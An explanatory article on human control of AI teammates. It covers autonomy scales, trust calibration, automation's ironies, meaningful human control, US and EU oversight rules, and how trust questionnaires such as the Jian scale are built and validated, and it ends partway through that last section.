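# Human control of AI teammates and the measurement of trust in them

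## What an AI teammate is, and what control and trust mean

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people working with machines that have their own role in the team. It is part of human factors, the field concerned with how people operate technical systems, and it borrows from computer science, robotics and the psychology of human teams. The machine may be software, a robot or a vehicle. Researchers repeatedly ask how much control people keep over the machine and whether they trust it as much as it deserves.

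Research on control and trust began with simpler machines. Engineers were ranking degrees of automation by the 1970s, and psychologists began studying trust in automation after personal computers had spread in the 1980s. Most of the field's concepts date from that work and are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an operator at a ground station works with a drone that films an area to find vehicles. The drone's software can label each vehicle as friendly, neutral or enemy, and the labels go onto a map that other people use to plan their movements. The operator cannot study every frame of video, and a wrong label may lead to deaths.

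### Teammate or tool

The psychologist Tom O'Neill and his colleagues reviewed 76 empirical studies of human-autonomy teams in 2022. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* gives the rule they used for what counts as such a team. It consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents, who depend on each other for both their actions and their outcomes and pursue a common goal as a group. Each member has a distinct role that the others recognise. The machine must also have some agency, which here means discretion over its own actions.

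The search drone can meet all of these conditions or fail any of them. Its role is to find and label vehicles, a job that another crew member would otherwise do. The drone and the operator are interdependent if the operator cannot fill the map without the drone's labels and the drone needs the operator's corrections. The drone has discretion if it chooses where to look next or proposes labels without waiting for a request. If it instead flies a route the operator typed in and sends back raw video, the two still depend on each other, but the drone has no discretion and is a remote camera rather than a teammate. A drone that searches another valley for another unit may have plenty of discretion, but it is not this operator's teammate.

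Automation performs a task within limits that its designers fixed beforehand, while autonomy involves some authority to choose actions and the ability to adapt to situations outside the original design. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with an imagined pilot who sets a heading on the autopilot and trusts it with his life without hesitation. The same pilot would probably balk at a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced his human wingman. His safety depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot does one fixed task that he can easily check, whereas the drone has to respond to events that nobody foresaw. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is partly subjective, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms.

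Some definitions require more than others. Lyons and colleagues list five elements: agency, communication, a way for people to understand what the machine intends, shared mental models (a common picture of the task and of each other's strengths and weaknesses), and interdependence. The 2023 review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes coexistence, cooperation and collaboration as steps towards closer interdependence, and reserves "teaming" for the closest collaboration combined with social bonding. Few search drones would meet that definition. O'Neill's conditions are the most practical for sorting experiments, because a reader can usually tell from the description of a task who had which role and who depended on whom. It is harder to establish whether people saw the machine as a member of the team, and O'Neill admits that the studies did not always make this clear.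 *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from 2026, reports that people at work tend to regard AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, and some researchers dispute that the word "teammate" fits a machine at all.

### Levels of autonomy

Control, in the drone's case, means the operator's power to approve, change or stop what the drone does. The usual measure of how much of that power remains is the level of autonomy, which is how much a machine may decide and do without a person's approval. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. It focused mainly on supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person monitors it, gives it new instructions and takes over at times. The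 scale has ten steps from full manual control to full autonomy. The table gives them in their usual modern form, applied to the labelling of one vehicle.

| Level | What the computer does | The search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator studies the video and labels the vehicle alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows the three possible labels |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows "neutral" and "enemy" |
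| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests "enemy" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | "Enemy" goes onto the map once the operator confirms |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | "Enemy" goes onto the map after ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | "Enemy" goes onto the map, and a message tells the operator |
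| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator learns of the label by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software determines whether the operator hears of the label |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The software labels the vehicle, and the operator has no say |

Researchers often draw the line between tool and teammate at level 5, the first level at which the software both proposes an action and carries it out. At lower levels, it only supplies options. This cutoff is convenient but rough, and O'Neill himself says researchers still need to examine whether a machine's level on this continuum is enough to make people treat it as a teammate.

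The common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" divide the same scale more coarsely. A person is in the loop when the machine acts only after the person has approved or decided, which covers levels 1 to 5. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Level 6 fits this description well. Level 7 fits only when the person can still undo the action. For example, an operator can erase a wrong label from a map if nobody has acted on it yet, but cannot call back a missile. Levels 8 and above do not fit, because the operator may never learn that a correction was needed.

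*Teammates Instead of Tools* tested four of these steps in a task much like the running example. Participants monitored four artificial teammates and had to make sure that every target was identified correctly. Each participant worked at all four levels, in varying order. At level 1, "manual", the agents detected objects and the participant identified them. At level 4, "advice", the agents suggested a target type. At level 5, "consent", they marked the type and the participant confirmed or changed it. At level 7, "veto", they marked the type and the participant could review and change it. This is looser control than the name implies, because a veto before the action belongs to level 6 on the ten-step scale. Conditions with the same label in different experiments may therefore give people quite different powers.

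A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The search drone might steer its camera by itself (gathering), label vehicles and show the labels to the operator (analysis), propose which vehicle to follow and wait for approval (decision), and then fly the pursuit without help (action). Two engineers asked for this drone's overall level of autonomy could reasonably give different answers, such as 5 and 9.

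The split matters for control because approval at one stage can give a person little control if the machine dominates the earlier stages. Our operator approves every pursuit, but she can choose only among vehicles that the camera filmed and the software flagged. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands for coordination. An operator who used to search for vehicles now checks the software's results, which is a different skill. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes more recent research on robots that goes further, treating autonomy as separate design choices about which functions go to the robot, which stay with the person, and how the division should shift as the task changes.

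### Trust and what it rests on

At level 1 the drone produces no labels, so the operator has none to trust. As the level rises, she checks less and depends more on work she has not seen. Her position fits the definition of trust that AI researchers use most often, which is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The definition comes from a 2004 article on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, and *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) also adopts it. It would make little sense to speak of the operator's trust if she could verify every label at a glance, which would remove the uncertainty, or if wrong labels had no consequences, which would remove her vulnerability. The vulnerability condition is a practical problem for experiments, because a participant who misjudges a simulated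 drone seldom has much to lose.

Lee and See named three bases for trust in a machine: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how well it does it, such as how often a drone labels vehicles correctly. Process is how the machine works. An operator may trust the drone because they understand that its software identifies vehicles by shape and think this method suits the terrain. Purpose is why the designers built the machine. A drone designed to find stranded civilians may be bad at identifying military vehicles, even if it finds civilians well.

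Performance, process and purpose build on three older factors from a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Ability is the other party's skill and competence, benevolence is how far its motives align with one's own, and integrity is whether it keeps to principles that one accepts. Performance is the machine version of ability, process of integrity, and purpose of benevolence. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that ability applies to machines far more clearly than the other two. A drone can be good at labelling vehicles, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a drone to wish its operator well. Lyons and colleagues report that Lee and See thought people who credit automation with benevolence are really judging its designers. Lyons and colleagues themselves expect that people may come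 to ascribe intentions to the machines as these grow more autonomous. A questionnaire item about a machine's good intentions may therefore measure different things in different people.

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean at least three things that researchers have to distinguish. Trustworthiness is a property of the drone, namely how much it deserves to be trusted regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Trust is the operator's attitude. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a label without looking at the video. The operator's trust depends on how trustworthy she perceives the drone to be, and her perception can be wrong if the drone has performed well by chance that morning or presents bad labels on a polished screen.

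The model by Mayer and his co-authors arranges these pieces in a sequence, and Kohn and colleagues use it to sort the ways of measuring trust. The operator starts with a general propensity to trust, which comes from her personality, culture and past experience. This propensity influences her view of the drone's ability, integrity and benevolence, and that view leads to trust, a willingness to depend on the drone. Whether she then relies on it depends on the risk she sees in the situation. She may accept a doubtful label over an empty desert but check every label near a village. The outcome of her choice, a correct map or a false alarm, changes her view of the drone, and the cycle repeats. Her initial propensity matters less as she gains experience with the drone.

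A person's reliance on a machine can therefore differ from their trust in it. One reason is self-confidence. Kohn and colleagues, drawing on early studies of automatic controllers, say that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A tired operator may accept labels from a drone she thinks mediocre because she trusts her own eyesight even less. Information about the particular case can also make reliance differ from trust. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see the reason for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Anyone using compliance to measure trust would have concluded that trust had doubled. The correlation may have disappeared because participants were now judging the reasons for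 a route, so their general attitude to the software mattered less.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

The aim is calibrated trust, which Lee and See define as trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. An operator who trusts the drone more than it deserves lets wrong labels onto the map, which is called misuse or over-reliance. If she trusts it too little, she rejects good labels or redoes the drone's work, and loses the time it was supposed to save. This is called disuse or under-reliance. A drone that is usually wrong deserves distrust, meaning the expectation that it will mislead or do harm. Scharowski and colleagues argue that AI research has paid too little attention to distrust.

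Trustworthiness also varies with circumstances. A drone might label 95 of 100 vehicles correctly on open ground but only 60 of 100 under trees. An operator who knows only its average accuracy might place the same moderate trust in it everywhere, which would result in disuse in the open and misuse under trees. She needs to adjust her trust to the terrain, so she has to know that terrain affects the drone's accuracy.

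Even when an operator's trust matches the machine's reliability, she can make bad decisions. Suppose the drone labels 90 vehicles in 100 correctly, and an operator who cannot tell its good labels from its bad ones accepts 90 and rejects ten at random. Her acceptance rate equals the drone's accuracy, but on average she accepts nine of the ten wrong labels and rejects nine correct ones. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This requires some clue in the individual case, such as a clearer image or a warning that the software is unsure. Researchers have devised several formulas for scoring both calibration and appropriate reliance, all of which require data on how often the machine was right. In a laboratory the experimenter decides that in advance, but on a real mission it may take weeks to find out, or may never be known.

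### Three ways to measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from other measures. Kohn and colleagues collected the methods in use and list sixteen kinds of self-report measure, nine behavioural ones and four physiological ones. Of the 76 studies of human-autonomy teams that O'Neill counted, 70 measured performance and only 24 measured trust.

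In self-report, the operator rates statements about the drone before, during or after a mission, usually on a numbered scale. Questions can cover her propensity to trust, her view of the drone's ability and her trust itself, which is more of the model than any other method covers. But the answers depend on how well she can judge her own attitudes. A single rating at the end of an hour is also a poor measure of her trust in the fortieth minute, when the drone mistook a tractor for a tank.

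Behavioural measures record what a person does when working with the AI: how often she accepts its labels, how long she hesitates, whether she opens the video to verify, and how soon she takes over. Recording these behaviours does not interrupt the task. In the model, they count as risk-taking, which comes after trust, but a person may also take a risk simply because she has calculated the odds, without trusting the AI. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study which records only reliance has not measured trust at all.

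Physiological measures of trust include the operator's gaze, heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and brain activity. They provide a continuous signal that does not depend on her assessment of herself. But Kohn and colleagues link heart rate and skin conductance to perceived risk as well as to trust, so a racing pulse may mean that the operator doubts the drone or only that she has noticed a risk, such as the village. The same researchers say that brain measures are promising but that automation research has made little use of them so far.

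Nearly all of these instruments come from studies of one person supervising one automated system. Kohn and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from a human-autonomy team, in which the machine has its own role, and cite evidence that the two differ in practice. A scale that works for an autopilot may leave out part of what a pilot wants to know about an AI wingman, such as whether it will help when he is in trouble.

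## Arguments about how much control people should keep

### Keeping people in charge

The main argument for keeping people in charge predates the idea of an AI teammate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which an operator supervises an automatic controller. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator mainly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

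Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Novices overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has watched a controller for years may perform like a novice on the day it fails. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

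The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time for that and has to make decisions with very little information.

Watching an automated system is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep looking for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when one fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Designers gave the computer the job because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, so even a fully attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look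 acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought too weak for the task.

Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem and attributed much of it to a loss of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around one, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In Endsley and Esin Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), participants did a navigation task with software that gave expert advice. When the software failed, participants' decisions were slower when their situation awareness was low. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working out the answer themselves to receiving it. In her slides *Situation awareness and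 the future of automation*, Endsley calls the general rule the automation conundrum. The more automation designers add, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and to be able to take over.

A formal requirement for human oversight can therefore fail in practice. Suppose the operator of the search drone has to confirm every label before it reaches the map, which is level 5 on the ten-step scale. The software sends her 200 labels an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Nearly all of them have been right for weeks, so she has stopped opening the video, and she has not identified a vehicle from raw footage since her training. When the drone moves from open ground to woodland and its labels get worse, she is unlikely to notice, and she is out of practice at correcting them. She keeps confirming labels without checking them, and the log records each one as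 a human decision.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but AI errors can be hard to notice. For example, a wrong label on a map looks just like a correct one. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new problems, including that people struggle to understand it and see its limits.

The best objection is that reliable automation usually helps. Lyons and colleagues report that in normal conditions it is associated with better performance and lower workload, and a person who checks everything adds delay and her own errors. Bainbridge herself described a study in which computer help reduced operators' performance, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The theory's predictive record is also doubtful. Jamieson and Skraaning say that in their twenty years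 of realistic simulator studies of complex control-room work, human factors models did little to predict performance.

These objections weaken the case for having people approve every routine decision more than the case for keeping them able to act. Average performance in normal operation reveals little about rare failures. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that even normal operation depends on people adapting. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to do an elaborate set-up before each heart operation so that a new monitoring system would show blood pressure in a usable form. Measuring only the machine's output would miss that work.

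Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. The computer could make decisions using methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. She thought it hopeless to expect a person to take over when a failure unfolds within seconds. Engineers then need a reliable automatic response, and if they cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Some later researchers go further and would not automate a task until the automation can take it over completely, because they think shared control causes most of the trouble.

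### Treating the machine as a teammate

Other researchers accept that people make poor monitors and conclude that people and machines should share the work more closely. In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues set out three requirements for this approach, which they called coactive design.

- **Observability** means that each member can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. The drone shows which fields it has searched and how sure it is of each label.
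- **Predictability** means that each member can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. The operator knows that the drone will finish one valley before it starts the next.
- **Directability** means that each can influence what the other does. The operator can send the drone back for a second look, and the drone can prompt her to examine a blurred image.

The requirements depend on one another. An operator needs to see what a drone is doing to know when to step in, and she needs a way to redirect it to prevent the mistakes she sees coming. The requirements can also conflict, because a drone that adapts well to new terrain is harder to predict. Observability has a drawback too. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that operators may learn little about how a process works if a display presents information so well that they need not think about it.

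The word "teammate" is more controversial than the requirements. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads designers and the public. Designers who imitate a human colleague may neglect what computers do better than people, such as searching huge records or running sensors continuously. His more serious complaint is that calling a machine a partner makes it easier for people and organisations to blame it for harm that only they can answer for. Shneiderman prefers words such as "supertool" and "control centre". He also argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less control. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

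*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) supports the objection with an argument about vulnerability. People in a team can be hurt, shamed or disappointed by what their teammates do. A machine has nothing to lose, and such an imbalance can undermine trust even between people. The review concludes that judgement should remain with people, because they bear the consequences.

*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human factors forum, reports a defense of the word "teammate" based on search-and-rescue dogs. Handlers treat the dogs as teammates although dogs lack human mental abilities, and nobody holds a dog legally responsible for a failed search. Another defense is that teams can have leaders. An article in Communications of the ACM defends the word "co-pilot" by arguing that a co-pilot takes direction from the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and is ultimately responsible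 for the flight.

Some evidence also suggests that the framing changes how people work. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by James Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with a person or an autonomous system and treated that partner as either a teammate or a tool. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, with as many going to the machine as to the person. But they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to the person, so they treated the machine as a teammate only in some respects.

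The replies show that a machine can have a role in a team without being anyone's equal, but they do not resolve Shneiderman's worry about blame. An organisation could still protect itself by saying "our AI teammate made the error", whatever researchers mean by "teammate". The three requirements don't depend on that word, since a designer could meet all of them in a machine that its manual calls a tool. The manual could still name the person responsible for the machine.

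The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed the field in 2022 at the request of the US Air Force's research laboratory. Their committee described people and AI as teams but thought much of the groundwork was missing. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, count 57 research objectives in the assessment. The National Academies wanted researchers to study directability as well as transparency and explanation, which earlier work had concentrated on.

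The committee also questioned the assumption that human and machine share a goal. An AI that has more information than a soldier on the ground may serve the wider mission in a way that conflicts with the soldier's own goal. People may then distrust it even though it performs well. The committee noted that members of a team do not have complete control over one another. Calling a machine a teammate therefore concedes some control to it, at least if the word has its usual meaning.

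The committee also did not think that calibrated trust would guarantee good results. It may make no difference when the operator and the drone fail in the same cases. If both mistake tractors for tanks in low light, knowing when to double-check the drone does not help the operator. The committee added that it can be sensible to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important.

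### Letting control shift with the situation

In both positions so far, designers settle the division of control in advance. Under adaptive autonomy, the machine's level of autonomy changes during the work. The search drone might ask the operator to confirm labels when she has time, and put them straight onto the map when she is busy with a radio call. The aim is to keep her involved enough to stay alert without overloading her.

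Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe the usual design as a loop. The system monitors signals such as heart rate, gaze and task demands, and a model uses them to estimate the person's workload or fatigue. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system takes over a task or hands one back. Simpler triggers also work without such a model. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge describes, a computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was already flying the aircraft.

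The main dispute is over whether the person or the machine should trigger the change. One argument for letting the machine decide is that overloaded people may be the last to realise they are overloaded, and deciding to hand over a task adds to their work. An observation quoted by Bainbridge also supports this. Operators let the computer assign most tasks when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is roughly the reverse of what a designer would want.

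But a machine that changes the division of work by itself can surprise the person. Barshi (2024) gives the example of an aircraft's automation switching from a climb to level flight as the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. Airlines work hard to teach pilots such sequences, but pilots still sometimes lose track of them. The surprise is worse when nobody has explained the change beforehand. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier models, and insisted that pilots of those models needed no new training. The crashes show what can happen when a machine takes control by a rule that the crew has never learned, though they are not evidence against adaptive autonomy itself, because the MAX software did not adapt to the pilots'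 workload.

Even a harmless surprise slows people down. Bainbridge cited evidence that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling when they choose the moment themselves, and expected that they would also need time to adjust to display changes. A person also has to know at every moment which tasks the machine is doing. Otherwise, an operator may leave a label unchecked because she thinks the drone is still waiting for her approval, or she may check one that is already on the map. Errors in the machine's estimate of her state add to the confusion. A system that treats a pulse raised by danger as a sign of overload may take decisions away from her at a bad time.

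One compromise lets the machine propose a change and the person accept it. In a test with 24 US Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues found that voluntary handoffs preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation better than forced ones. Another compromise is the playbook, in which a person calls a named plan, such as "search the valley", and the machine works out the details within its limits. The National Academies point out that this saves work only if the person actually delegates some authority. Asking for consent also fails in the emergencies where adaptive autonomy is most attractive, when the operator is too busy or confused to answer.

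### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners began to speak of "meaningful human control" in debates over autonomous weapons in the 2010s. Most agreed that a person pressing a button without information or time did not have it, but few could say what would count. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions to systems made up of people and machines.

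Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

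Suppose the search drone, flying over woodland, labels a farmer's tractor as an enemy vehicle. The operator confirms the label within a few seconds, and a gun crew that relies on the map destroys the tractor. The tracking condition fails even though a human was in the loop, because the software classifies vehicles by shape and heat alone and does not take into account the commander's wish to spare civilians. Even if children had been climbing onto the trailer, which would have mattered a great deal to the commander, the label would have been the same.

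Tracing also fails, because none of the people involved knew enough to count as the responsible person. The developers knew how often the drone mislabels vehicles under trees, but not that gunners would use the map. The commander knew about the gunners but had never seen the test results. The operator had learned only how to confirm labels.

The unit could fix both faults without asking for more approvals. The software could withhold the "enemy" label under trees and wherever people are close to a vehicle, and an officer who has studied the test results could take responsibility for where the drone flies. The drone might then meet both conditions at level 7, where it puts labels on the map by itself and informs the operator. So a machine's level on the ten-step scale does not determine whether people have meaningful control over it, and they can lack that control even at a low level.

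Critics can object that this should not be called control, because nobody can exercise it when it matters. The officer who approved the flight area last month cannot recall a shell today. Chiou and Lee similarly say that tracking and tracing do not fully deal with problems that arise from moment to moment between person and machine. They propose adding responsivity, the machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations, but they say nobody has yet developed an instrument to measure it.

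The tracking condition also does not settle which reasons should take priority when they conflict. A commander may want both to spare civilians and to strike quickly, and the farmer has reasons that perhaps no one in the chain of command shares. The condition is more useful for finding faults, as in the tractor case, than for certifying that a system has enough human control.

### What binding rules require

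Two of the best-known rules on human control avoid the phrase "meaningful human control". One is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons in the American military. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

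The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander may exercise it by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may supervise. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed search drone, even when gunners fire at vehicles the drone has mapped.

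The directive's text may soon change because a memo President Trump issued in June 2026 requires an update. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

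Military practice may be changing faster than the directive. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Bainbridge thought monitoring was the task people were least suited to, and the word "appropriate" in the directive does not rule it out.

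Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The Act exempts systems built solely for military use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
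- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output,
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

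Article 14 is more detailed than the directive and comes close to requiring observability and directability. But it does not specify how to show that oversight is effective. It sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch and no limit on how many cases one person may handle in an hour. Awareness of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard if Bainbridge was right, because knowing that one's attention fades after half an hour does not prevent it from fading.

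These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

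## Questionnaires that measure trust

The EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay aware that they may rely on an AI system too much. An employer who wants to know whether its overseers trust a system too much needs a way to measure that trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire.

In a trust questionnaire, or scale, people rate statements such as "I can trust the system", often from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and researchers average the ratings. Some researchers instead ask a single question or write their own statements for one study. Scharowski and colleagues advise against both, because usually nobody has checked what such questions measure, and the results are hard to compare with other studies.

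### How researchers build and check a scale

Researchers who want a trust scale for operators of the search drone first need a definition of trust, because it determines which statements, or items, belong on the scale. "The drone labels vehicles correctly" is about the drone's ability, and "I will accept its labels without checking" is about what the operator intends to do. Both bear on trust, but Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and neither item describes the attitude itself. The researchers then write more items than they need, give them to a large group of people, and drop the ones that are confusing or add little.

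Factor analysis shows how many separate things the items measure. It starts from the correlations between them. If operators who agree that the drone is reliable nearly always agree that it is dependable, a single underlying attitude, or factor, could explain both answers. In the simplest model, each answer equals the factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus whatever is peculiar to that item. The correlation between two items should then equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Exploratory factor analysis lets the data suggest how many factors there are. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes the number in advance and tests how well the model reproduces the data. Researchers usually judge the fit by several statistics, including these:

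- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity. It should be below 0.06.
- SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is the typical gap between the correlations the model implies and the actual ones. It should be at most 0.08.
- CFI (comparative fit index) shows how much better the model does than one in which the items are unrelated. It should be at least 0.95.

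These cutoffs are rules of thumb, and a model can meet some of them and miss others.

Researchers also check internal consistency, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha values above 0.8 count as good, but a high alpha does not prove that a scale measures only one thing. For example, a scale might have seven items about trust and five about distrust, with the distrust ratings reversed so that a higher score always means more trust. If items of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and items of different kinds at 0.4, the average of all 66 pairwise correlations is about 0.54 and alpha is 0.93, although the scale measures two things.

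A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers test its validity by comparing scores with other information. Scores should correlate with measures of closely related attitudes, correlate less with measures of different ones, and predict outcomes that trust ought to influence. They should also respond to real changes in the system. If a drone's labeling accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, operators' scores should fall too. If they don't, either the operators did not notice the change or the scale cannot detect it.

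Researchers who change the wording of a scale need to validate it again. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the questionnaire they use in more than half of publications, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few of them validate the modified version.

### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most widely used trust scale comes from engineers at the State University of New York at Buffalo, who developed it for the US Air Force. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report, first described the scale, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it as a journal article in 2000. Earlier questionnaires had taken their items from theories of trust, but the Buffalo researchers started from ordinary words. They also wanted to test the common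 assumption that trust and distrust are opposites. They had reason to doubt it, because one of them had helped to show that comfort and discomfort when sitting are separate things.

The researchers began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also described trust and distrust in their own words, which supplied new candidates. The researchers then removed most of the unrelated words and the ambiguous ones, such as "assertion", leaving 96.

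Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. The researchers kept 15 words close to trust and 15 opposed to it. Thirty people then each rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, but only ten of them did so with automated systems in mind.

The researchers used cluster analysis to sort the 30 words into twelve groups of similar meaning, then wrote one statement for each group. "Deception", "lie", "phony" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive". A group that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable". The number twelve was partly the researchers' choice, because they cut the cluster tree where it gave about as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had. The table shows the items, which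 people rate from 1 to 7.

| Worded for distrust | Worded for trust |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in the system |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | The system provides security |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | The system has integrity |
| I am wary of the system | The system is dependable |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | The system is reliable |
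| | I am familiar with the system |
| | I can trust the system |

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as one dimension because, in the 120 ratings, words with higher average ratings for trust had lower average ratings for distrust. The correlation was −0.95 for automated systems and almost the same for the other two contexts. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that a separate distrust scale was unnecessary. Researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all twelve ratings, as *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes.

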